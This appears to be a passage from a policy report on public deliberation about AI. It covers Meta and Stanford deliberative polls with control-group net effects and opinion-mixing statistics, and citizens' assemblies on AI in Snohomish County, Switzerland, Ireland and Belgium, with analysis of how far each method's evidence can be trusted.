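Davies learned most about framing. Davies had followed each fear about the future with a hope so that nobody would leave frightened, but one participant said afterward that this made the talk too positive. Davies now suggests showing quotations from named people on both sides of each debate and handing out a list of possible actions, from writing better prompts to resisting AI. Much of this criticism came over tea and cake after the formal session, so a county that leaves no time for informal conversation would miss it.

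The trial is a useful guide to running such a session, but it can't show how the session affected participants, because nobody measured their knowledge or views before and after. Davies designed it for a project that hopes to support community conversations about AI around the world, and the material would have to change from place to place. For example, the talk in the village hall included a pioneer of the field who had worked at a hospital in the same county. Recorded group conversations have already been used internationally on other subjects. Cortico worked with the youth organization JA Worldwide to record more than 200 of its alumni from 64 countries, and three young participants went on to train as analysts.

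### Listening circles

A listening circle has stricter rules than the village hall session. People take turns responding to a prompt while everyone else listens without interrupting or replying. Some groups pass around an object, and only the person holding it may talk. The rules keep confident speakers from taking over, as Sanders complained they do in deliberation, but they also stop anyone from challenging a false statement until the round is over.

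Advocates of recorded conversation also claim that it can help people who never meet understand one another. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) proposes that separate groups each hold a structured conversation and then exchange excerpts from the recordings. In the county, claimants might hear a fraud investigator describe a case that went wrong, and investigators might hear claimants describe waiting for a payment. The paper argues that a well-facilitated conversation will produce high-quality material for others to hear.

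That is an argument about design, and measurements of the effects are harder to find. Cortico presents the Madison project as building "equity and trust", but its account gives no figures for trust before or after. Even a good conversation can lead to an unfair selection of clips, since whoever chooses them can pick the most moving story over the most typical one. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign some groups to a listening circle and others to an ordinary meeting, then ask both a month later how well they understood the other side. Researchers have run a controlled experiment on AI interviews combined with a visualization, but answering a chatbot is different from sitting in a circle of neighbors.

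### What 40 interviews can show

Small numbers matter less for some purposes than for others. Suppose the county interviews 40 claimants chosen at random, and 5 percent of all claimants have lost money because they share a phone with a relative. If everyone with the problem mentions it, the chance that the county hears about it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Forty interviews would probably uncover a problem that affects one claimant in 20, even if no one at the county had thought to include it in a questionnaire. But they would give little indication of how common the problem is. If two of the 40 people mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Organizers of listening projects also rarely choose people at random. They often look for those with the most to tell, which improves the chance of finding a problem but means the percentage who report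 it can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The interviews also wouldn't show which policy the claimants would choose. A woman who describes waiting three weeks for rent money has given the county a strong reason to pay faster, but she hasn't said whether she would accept more false accusations of fraud in return.

These methods therefore work best early, before the county writes its survey or sets the options for a deliberative poll. The questions can come from the claimants' stories, as they came from residents' stories in Madison.

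### The burden of being heard

Telling an official about a missed rent payment is harder on the speaker than filling in a form. Researchers and agencies most often approach the people with the most useful experience of welfare, policing or housing. Each new project may ask these people to recount the same painful events again, usually without their having seen what resulted from the last account they gave.

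*Come to us first* (2024) draws on interviews with community organizations that had joined AI projects for social good. The organizations made critical contributions, but the results fell short of their expectations, and the measures of success didn't match their goals. They then lowered their goals and came to see the smaller ones as worthwhile. An evaluator who asked only at the end whether the partnership had been valuable could easily have missed their disappointment.

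Organizations can neglect what people tell them even when they intend to use it. The MIT Media Lab worked with a North Carolina school district that gathered families' stories about two new magnet schools. The district's staff were committed to using the stories but had no experience analyzing this kind of material, and needed outside experts to make sense of it. An organization that budgets for the meetings but not for the months it takes to code the recordings will end up with material that nobody uses.

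The county could start with its appeals files and caseworkers' notes, which probably contain hundreds of accounts of late payments and wrong decisions, and invite claimants to talk only about what those records leave unclear. It should pay them for their time and tell them which official will receive the findings and when to expect a reply. Under community-led governance, claimants would also control how others use their accounts. If the county has already signed the contract and can't change the software, it shouldn't hold the sessions.

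## Deliberative polls with control groups

The county can learn from interviews with claimants which problems to fix, but not which remedy residents would choose after hearing the arguments for each. Deliberative polls are meant to reveal that choice. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run a series of them on AI, several in partnership with Meta. Most of these polls had a control group, whose members answered the same surveys but took no part in the deliberation.

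### How a deliberative poll runs

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford held a forum on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, treat it as four separate polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which all followed the same steps:

1. YouGov surveyed about 4,000 members of its online panel in each country. They rated a list of proposals from 0 to 10 and said whether they would join an online discussion.
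2. About a third were interested. The organizers invited some of them, chosen at random, and made the rest the control group.
3. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted these materials.
4. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups, with software as the moderator.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts, who answered them in front of everyone.
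6. Participants and controls answered the survey again.

In all, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls finished. YouGov's panel members are volunteers, so the samples were not strictly random. YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling the person. The average American ratings were:

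| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| Controls | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |

The net effect is the change among participants minus the change among controls:

−0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

The drop among forum participants was nearly a full point, but people who only filled in the two surveys showed a drop more than a third as large. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the forum's effect.

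Subtracting the control group's change also leaves fewer significant results overall. American participants changed their average rating significantly on 16 of 36 proposals, but only four of the net effects were significant. Some of the other 12 changes may still be real, because a net effect contains the random error of both groups and is harder to detect. But four is a modest number, since about two of 36 tests would look significant by chance alone. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 net effects were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. So the forum did change opinions, but some of the individual results are probably due to chance.

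Effects that recur in several countries are the most believable. In this table of net effects, an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
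| Rely mainly on sources from the user's own country | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

Participants in all four countries moved against secret use of their conversations and toward open use that they could control. The largest effect in Germany, on national sources, is less convincing. German participants raised their average rating from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's average fell from 6.02 to 5.49. More than half of the net effect comes from that fall in the control group, which did not deliberate. The two groups also began 0.7 points apart, so part of the effect may be a chance difference between them shrinking over time.

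A net effect near zero can be informative too. American participants' average rating for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance, was 7.50 before the forum and 7.55 afterward. Chang and colleagues count such stable opinions as considered judgments because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. In an ordinary survey, the same average could reflect firm convictions or guesses.

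### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The poll closest to the county's problem took place in October 2025 and dealt with a Colorado law. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the law mostly regulates companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make, or contribute substantially to, important decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use predictive systems. Screening software is a predictive system, whereas Meta's 2023 forum was about chatbots.

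The Colorado groups were too small to detect anything but large effects. Given the margins of error, support for a proposal would have to differ by about 18 percentage points between Colorado participants and controls before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about nine points for the national groups. A county that wants to know what its own residents think after deliberating would need several hundred of them to take part, regardless of how many people participate nationally.

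Legislators had passed the law in 2024. At about the time of the poll, the governor asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to settle a long dispute over it. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that they agreed on a replacement in March 2026. Enforcement of the original law was then due to begin on June 30, according to Government Technology. Stakeholders negotiated the replacement while a random sample considered the same law separately. The poll's results could have informed the negotiators about public opinion, but proving that they used the results would require tracing a provision to them.

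### AI glasses in two countries

In November 2025 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results for 319 Americans, and a second report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers 261 Indians. These percentages supported each proposal:

| Proposal | US before | US after | India before | India after |
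|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2 | 16.0 | 52.5 | 39.4 |
| The wearer controls processing and capture | 72.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6 | 38.9 | 64.9 | 74.1 |
| The AI assistant decides how people use them in public | 21.5 | 19.6 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8 | 24.3 | 42.2 | 37.0 |

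Both groups became more opposed to glasses that start recording on their own. American support fell only slightly because it was already low, but opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. The two countries differed on government rules as much afterward as before. One Indian participant said the government had the "strongest authority" in public affairs, while Americans tended to doubt government's motives and competence.

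The seven-point rise in American support for government rules probably came mostly from undecided people choosing a side, with very little of it from opponents changing their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 10.6 to 3.2 percent, while the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. In India, where few people had been undecided, the average rating rose significantly.

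The Indian answers also show why a deliberative poll may not settle a conflict. After deliberating, 74.1 percent wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public, 71.4 percent wanted people to decide for themselves, and 53.3 percent wanted companies to decide. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support incompatible ones. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* describes a slight Indian preference for government, a fair description of a lead of less than three points. Stanford calls the Indian sample representative, but it was 62 percent male and only 18 percent rural, while most Indians live in rural areas.

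These figures all compare participants' answers before and after the forum. The forum had a control group, but the American report compares that group with participants only at the start, to show that the two were alike. Without the control group's later answers, nobody can calculate the net effects, and the chatbot forum showed how much those can differ from before-and-after changes.

### The industry forum on AI agents

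That same month, Stanford ran an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, and 503 people in the United States and India deliberated. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that this last preference held in both countries, and that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

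These two summaries give no percentages from before or after the discussion and mention no control group, so they show which safeguards participants liked, but not how many people wanted each one or whether the discussion had persuaded them. The summary of the Colorado poll at least gives the size of its control groups.

Stanford announced that more companies would join a second forum in 2026. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's invitation to a July 2026 symposium, listed only the 2025 forum among the lab's earlier work.

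### Do people change places?

Average opinion can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. It can also move because everyone shifts a little the same way, perhaps just to fit in. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured opinion mixing, which averages miss. Opinion mixing is the extent to which people change places relative to one another, so that some of a proposal's strongest supporters end up among its doubters.

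Suppose four county residents rate AI screening from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, with two possible outcomes:

| Resident | Before | After, everyone shifts | After, people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The final ratings are 3, 5, 7 and 9 in both cases, so the average and the spread are identical. To tell the cases apart, Goyal and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). It looks at every pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does so after:

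τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A lower τ means that more pairs of people have changed order. Four people make six pairs. If everyone shifts without changing places, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If Ana overtakes Ben and Carla, two pairs reverse and four keep their order, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for the 2023 chatbot forum and for a 2022 Meta forum on bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The figures for τ are medians across all the questions:

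| | 2022 forum | 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|
| τ, participants | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| τ, controls | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Questions with more mixing among participants | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
| Questions with more disagreement afterward, participants | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |
| Questions with more disagreement afterward, controls | 2 of 71 | 1 of 44 |

The result is very consistent, but the effect is small. The 2023 τ of 0.33 means that about 34 percent of pairs of participants switched order, compared with about 31 percent among the controls. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens without deliberation, because people give different answers to the same question a few weeks apart.

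The statistic doesn't show what caused the remaining three points. Goyal and colleagues are inclined to attribute them to people reconsidering in light of good arguments, but the points could also come from participants who answered the second survey carelessly at the end of a long weekend, or from persuasive speakers who pulled different groups in different directions.

The bottom two rows of the table are a reason to be cautious about claiming that deliberation reduces polarization. Controls' opinions almost always converged, apparently because answering a survey twice has that effect. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. In 2022, disagreement on the typical question fell less among participants than among controls. However, people with extreme views moved toward the middle slightly more if they had deliberated.

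Goyal and colleagues studied discussions within groups at a 2021 event that had 617 participants from American colleges and no control group. They used OpenAI's models to code 6,232 statements for whether the speaker supported the proposal, offered new ideas, or gave examples or anecdotes. In groups that voiced more support, members moved further toward the proposal, including those who had said nothing about it. This link was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

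Goyal and colleagues call this evidence for well-reasoned arguments. But anecdotes also counted as justification, so the finding fits Lynn Sanders's case for testimony at least as well. It also doesn't establish that the arguments changed opinions, since a group already convinced by the briefing would both speak in favor and show a change of opinion.

### Information or discussion?

The control groups in Meta's forums received no briefing, so the net effect combines everything that only participants experienced: the reading, videos, discussions, experts, and perhaps the knowledge that a company was interested in their views. If a good leaflet produces most of the effect, the county could skip the more expensive parts.

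A third group would help separate these. The county could randomly assign some residents to answer surveys only, some to read the briefing as well, and some to do everything. If support for AI screening fell by 2 points in the first group, 8 in the second and 12 in the third, the briefing would account for 6 points, and the discussions and experts for another 4. Respondents to a University of Maryland survey were roughly like the middle group. They read arguments for and against regulating decision-making AI without discussing them, and 79 percent favored a government test before companies could use such programs. No one from the same sample was assigned to deliberate, so the figure can't show what discussion would have added.

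If the briefing matters, so does who writes it. Meta develops the materials with Stanford and outside experts, and has a say in the agenda. For the industry forum, reviewers included the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. Some reviewers also appeared as experts, so the question session might not correct something they had missed in the briefing.

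In all 11 national samples that Stanford reports from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was higher after the event than before. The increase ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. These are before-and-after changes, not comparisons with a control group. A slanted briefing is one possible explanation. Another is that some people tried chatbots for the first time. During the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used one rose from 60 to 71 percent. Those participants also became more aware that chatbots reproduce biases and turned against the secret use of their conversations, neither of which someone writing a briefing to promote AI would aim for. A stricter test would be to have critics of AI write a second version of the briefing and assign participants to the two versions at random.

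Even a balanced briefing may not teach people much about how the technology works. In the glasses forum, the share of Americans who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38 to 55 percent, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12 to 13 percent.

### Software as the moderator

Training a moderator for every small group is expensive, so Stanford built software to moderate the discussions. The platform puts about five to 12 people in a video call, manages a queue of speakers and gives each 45 seconds at a time. It prompts quiet people to contribute, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and lets the group vote on when to move to the next proposal. At the end, participants draft and rank their questions for the experts.

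Equal turns don't guarantee that everyone contributes. In the 2021 college event, on average, 28 percent of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal. Over 90 percent of Americans in the glasses forum agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20 percent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, a high figure for a moderator that is supposed to be neutral. The survey results don't show whether those people objected to its prompts, its list of arguments or something else.

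*New Paper* (2026), from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, raises the broader objection that too much automation removes the friction through which people learn to reason together. A claimant who wants to describe a wrongly stopped payment may need more than 45 seconds, and a human moderator could let them continue. Meta's forums can't show how the software compares with a human moderator, because every participant had the same moderator. To make that comparison, organizers would have to assign some groups to a human.

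### Who drops out, and for how long opinions last

Random assignment makes participants and controls comparable only if similar people stay in both groups. In the 2023 forum, 39 percent of those invited took part, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend is a much bigger commitment than answering a questionnaire, so the two groups may end up with different kinds of people. Before deliberation, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals in Germany and on one in the United States. Subtracting each group's starting point removes those gaps, but the comparison is still biased if the people who turn up are also more willing to change their minds.

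Attrition can be just as heavy elsewhere. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll that began with 1,068 people. Of these, 570 were in the treatment and control groups, and 271 of those 570 completed the final survey.

One remedy is to survey everyone invited, including those who stayed home, and compare them with the controls. This comparison wouldn't depend on who chose to come, but the effect would look smaller. If the American no-shows had changed their ratings exactly as the controls did, a net effect of −0.60 among the 41 percent who attended would shrink to about −0.24 among everyone invited. In Brazil, YouGov sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended, so this comparison isn't possible there.

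Another problem is that Chang and colleagues' significance tests treat participants as independent, although people who talk in the same small group tend to change their views in the same direction, as the college event suggests. The tests may therefore make some effects look more certain than they are. Participants in the 2023 forum joined up to four sessions, and the software may have put them in new groups each time, which would have reduced the problem.

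Participants also answered the second survey right after the last expert session, when the arguments were fresh. The results therefore can't show whether Americans who turned against the secret use of past conversations kept that view. A county deciding on a contract that lasts for years should survey both groups again after six months before it treats a change of opinion as lasting.

### What Meta did with the results

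Meta has named one product change that followed from a forum. It says the 2022 metaverse discussions "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. This counts as documented uptake, though only Meta knows whether it would have built the tool anyway.

The record on AI is thinner. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that the 2024 forum on AI agents involved nearly 900 people in five countries and a control group of 1,033. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants accepted agents that remember past conversations, provided users knew about it and had control. Meta says this supports its vision of personalized AI but doesn't name anything it changed. For the glasses, Meta says only that its product teams receive briefings on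 the forum.

Meta has promised to publish updates on how it uses the forums. It could easily start with the 2023 results by stating, for each of its chatbots, whether users are told when the chatbot draws on their past conversations and whether they can delete those conversations.

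## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly have to settle on a joint text, whereas Indian participants in Meta's glasses forum could support rules that contradicted one another. In 2026 Snohomish County, a part of the Seattle area with more than 870,000 residents, held an assembly on how the county government should use AI, a question close to the benefits example.

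### Snohomish County, from invitation to vote

The Snohomish County council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). In August, two local broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported that city employees in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) says that reporting helped prompt the assembly, although by HeraldNet's dates the vote came first. Civic Genius, a program of the nonprofit National Civic League, organized the assembly, and five foundations supported it.

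Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to county addresses and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organizations and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address. It then used software to randomly select 40 of the people who replied, matching the group to the county on traits such as age, gender, race and location. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the company Civic Marketplace, reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. Accounts that say 40 residents deliberated, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, therefore include some people who never took part. A group that loses more than a quarter of its members may no longer match the county.

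Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than the state's minimum wage. The organizers also provided childcare.

The first weekend, in early May, was mainly for learning. Speakers over the course of the assembly included university researchers, a law professor, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. Members went through a list in small groups of AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, license plate cameras and Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask a caller. Some members were annoyed to find that the county had made so many decisions without them.

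No county employee spoke to the assembly because the county executive kept staff away to protect its independence. Several members, however, wanted to question the employees whose work they were writing rules for. Nate Nehring, a council member who sponsored the assembly, had recommended sending IT staff. The organizers could have met both concerns by having staff answer factual questions in front of everyone and leave before the discussion began.

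On the second weekend, members acted out scenes. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an automated 911 operator that failed to recognize the emergency. A scene like this makes a risk easy to understand, but it could also bias the discussion unless members act out another in which the software gets help to someone sooner. Members then posted written ideas on the walls for others to comment on. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15 percent, while others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent.

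On the third weekend, in June, members edited the proposals and voted on them anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. These are some of the results:

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Use AI only where it is the best solution | 100% |
| Have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Over 95% |
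| Tell residents immediately when they are communicating with an AI system | Over 95% |
| Audit AI systems, with the riskiest on their own schedule | Over 95% |
| Create a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees | At least 80% |
| Use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job | 79% (failed) |

If all 29 members voted, the proposal on replacing employees received 23 votes, one short of the 24 required under the 80 percent rule. Six people could therefore block a proposal that the other 23 supported. Participant Jessica Rhodes, who described herself as "very against AI", nevertheless told KNKX that the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their jobs. The final report listed proposals with 50 to 80 percent support as having "broad support", so the council could still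 see this one.

The unanimous recommendation that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who decides what is best, or whether saving money counts. The recommendation about harmful results is more useful. For benefits software, it would require a caseworker to check each refusal and give the claimant a way to appeal.

Members also argued about the scope of the assembly. Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centers. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, explains that the facilitators had to keep to the remit, the specific question the council wanted advice on (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually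 agreed to include them as an appendix. This was a sensible compromise, though the appendix doesn't show how many of the 29 members agreed with the recommendations.

### The county's response

Before the assembly met, the council passed a resolution supporting it and agreed to receive its recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. HeraldNet's editorial board expected the council to also hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would adopt, which it wouldn't, and why.

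Members were due to present their report on July 8, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, covered the council's recognition of their work the following week. Council member Jared Mead, the other sponsor, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that filing the proposals away would be a disappointment. New America's announcement of a discussion with both sponsors on November 2 described the recommendations but no county rule based on them, and the public record so far doesn't show that the council has adopted any.

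The council has no duty to adopt all 35 recommendations. Whether it gives a reasoned answer to each would be a fairer test of whether it took the assembly seriously. The answers would also give members something to show the neighbors who weren't chosen.

### An assembly and a survey in Switzerland

In November 2025, half a year before the Snohomish assembly, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days deliberating on AI. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, commissioned the assembly with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed and ran it. The EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz funded it. Members could address anything about AI in Swiss society, a much broader remit than Snohomish County's.

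EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organizers chose them:

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age group and sex.
2. Everyone at those addresses received an invitation to answer a survey about AI, and 734 people did.
3. Of these, 177 said they were willing and available to attend all four days.
4. The organizers gave each volunteer a chance of selection that depended on age, sex, education and politics, so that the final group would come close to the population. They then drew 40 names, replacing anyone who declined.

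The weighted draw offset some of the differences between people who answer a survey and people who will give up two weekends:

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves at 8–10 on a scale from left (0) to right (10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

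It could not correct for the 90 percent of people who ignored the letter. EPFL suspects that the technical subject discouraged some people who knew little about AI. If so, both the survey and the assembly overrepresent people who are comfortable with AI, and the finding that 87 percent had used an AI tool probably overstates use in the region as a whole.

Members heard from experts and politicians on the first day and part of the second. They identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five, and wrote proposals for each on the last day. The format called for two proposals for society and two for policymakers on each issue, or 20 in total, although the English translation lists only 19.

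Because the survey and the assembly covered the same subject in the same region, it is tempting to read the difference between them as the effect of deliberation:

| Subject | Survey | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Who should govern AI | 31% said mainly the Swiss government, 27% didn't know | A new federal office for AI and an independent audit body |
| Telling humans from AI | 90% wanted AI systems to identify themselves | A label for work made by humans |
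| Cybercrime | 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses | A federal task force |
| Jobs | 59% were very or extremely concerned about losses | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Social life | No question | More money for sports clubs, scouts and theater |

The survey measured how many people shared a worry, while the assembly proposed ways to address it. The assembly also raised the fear of an "all-AI" world in which people spend less time together, a subject the survey's designers had left out. However, the report gives no vote counts for individual proposals, so readers cannot tell whether 21 or 40 members supported the levy.

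The survey and the assembly differed in more than discussion, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Survey respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9 percent of all choices. The assembly made work one of its five issues. Discussion may have persuaded members that jobs mattered more, but the assembly also had room for more priorities. Its members were also volunteers, who may have cared more about jobs from the start.

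On average, the 39 members who filled in EPFL's exit survey reported a more favorable view of AI than before, but there was no control group to compare them with. EPFL could have made a much better comparison with little extra effort by sending the same questionnaire again to the 40 members and to the volunteers who didn't attend. There were up to 137 of these volunteers, and the many who missed out only because of the draw would have served as a control group.

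Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI Center at EPFL, an organizer of the assembly, gave the opening expert talk, which covered Swiss AI initiatives. Members later proposed lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped build, as examples. They may well have reached the same view without Salathé, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey. Still, an organizer that could benefit from a recommendation should leave the main talk to someone else.

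Nobody with the power to adopt the proposals had promised to respond to them. Two members of the national parliament did speak at the assembly, which gives the proposals a possible route into politics. EPFL offers the proposals as a basis for academic and political debate. Salathé hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

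### An Irish jury and a Belgian panel

The Irish citizens' jury of 2024 was smaller and had a narrower subject. IPPOSI, an organization that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, convened 24 members of the public to consider the use of AI in healthcare. A narrow subject lets a small group go into more detail, and patients have direct experience of what happens when a diagnosis is late or a record is wrong. But IPPOSI does not run hospitals or write health law, so it would be up to the health service and the government to act on the jury's conclusions.

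The Belgian panel had a more powerful sponsor but worse timing. Belgium's government convened it in early 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends to discuss how the EU should deal with AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape the law. It could still inform how governments applied the law or what they did next.

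### What case reports can and cannot show

These accounts are good evidence that assemblies on AI are feasible. In Snohomish County, software engineers worked with people who hadn't known what a large language model was, and together they produced rules that a council could debate. Case reports also record members' reasons, which are more informative than a change in an average rating. For example, one member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all but came to see its value for services such as translation.

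The evidence can't show that the assembly was better than another method. The same 29 people might have written similar rules after one day or after reading a good leaflet, and a panel of caseworkers and claimants might have written better ones. Youngblood takes the overlap between different groups' ideas as a sign that those ideas will have broad appeal. But the groups heard the same speakers, and the facilitators moved people between tables, so the groups weren't independent. A second assembly with different members, speakers and facilitators would be a stronger test.

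The people who write these accounts are often involved in the events they describe. The article in partnership with Civic Marketplace quotes the company's chief executive, who spoke at the assembly, praising the members' questions. FIDE North America, a group that specializes in citizens' assemblies, was to evaluate the process independently, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says the group would also advise on the design. That role would give it close knowledge of the process but also a reason to find that it worked.

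### Which questions suit an assembly

Ovadya and colleagues argued that many decisions about AI are about values, and that ordinary people shouldn't make the technical ones. Mead is more confident in the public and says assembly members "probably know more about AI" than the council members who will vote on their proposals. Both may be right, because forty hours is enough to learn more about AI than a busy politician knows, but not enough to learn how to work out why a program flags the wrong people.

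The harder problem is that many questions mix the two. Take the argument about whether to drop an AI system at a 5 or a 15 percent error rate. Suppose benefits software screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the county is choosing between two programs:

| | Frauds caught | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Total errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2% |
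| Program B flags suspicious claims | 180 | 588 | 608 | 6.1% |

Program A meets the 5 percent limit although it does nothing, while Program B fails. Under the 15 percent limit, a program could wrongly flag almost 1,500 honest people and still pass. Using a single error rate means treating a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally bad, which is a value judgment hidden in a technical measure. An assembly is well suited to deciding how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud caught, but it needs a statistician to turn that decision into a limit auditors can check.

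Assemblies can also go wrong by choosing the technology themselves. The Swiss members suggested an encrypted digital signature, perhaps using blockchain, as part of a label for human work. A signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but a person can sign an essay that a chatbot wrote. Letting people know what they are reading was a reasonable aim for citizens to set, but engineers should have chosen the means.

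Assemblies are least suited to emergencies. If the county's software starts stopping hundreds of valid payments, someone has to turn it off before the rent is due. But residents could decide in advance how many wrongly stopped payments should trigger a shutdown, who can order one and who must approve a restart. They could meet again afterward to judge whether the limits were right. The Snohomish proposal to stop using a system that fails an audit was a rule of this kind.

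Setting limits in advance may work only for problems that members can foresee. To address this, the Snohomish assembly proposed an oversight board that would classify systems by risk and continue the work after the assembly dissolved. The board would help with new tools, but only if the county gave it staff, money and access to county contracts.

### Proposals for a global assembly

A county can regulate its own software but has little influence over the companies that build the underlying models. Hélène Landemore has proposed an assembly on how fast companies should develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That question is partly about values, because people who expect a cure for their illness could reasonably want a different pace from people who expect to lose their jobs. Both groups have a claim to be heard before companies decide for them. Whether a particular model is safe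 to release is a separate question for technical evaluators.

The first objection is to a global assembly's mandate, since people around the world may not accept being outvoted by one another. Lafont's complaint about blind deference is also stronger when eight billion people are not taking part. In an assembly of 100 with seats allocated by population, each member would represent about 82 million people. India and China would have about 35 seats between them, the United States would have four, and most countries would have none. Such an assembly could only advise, though the companies that now set the pace of AI development have no public mandate either.

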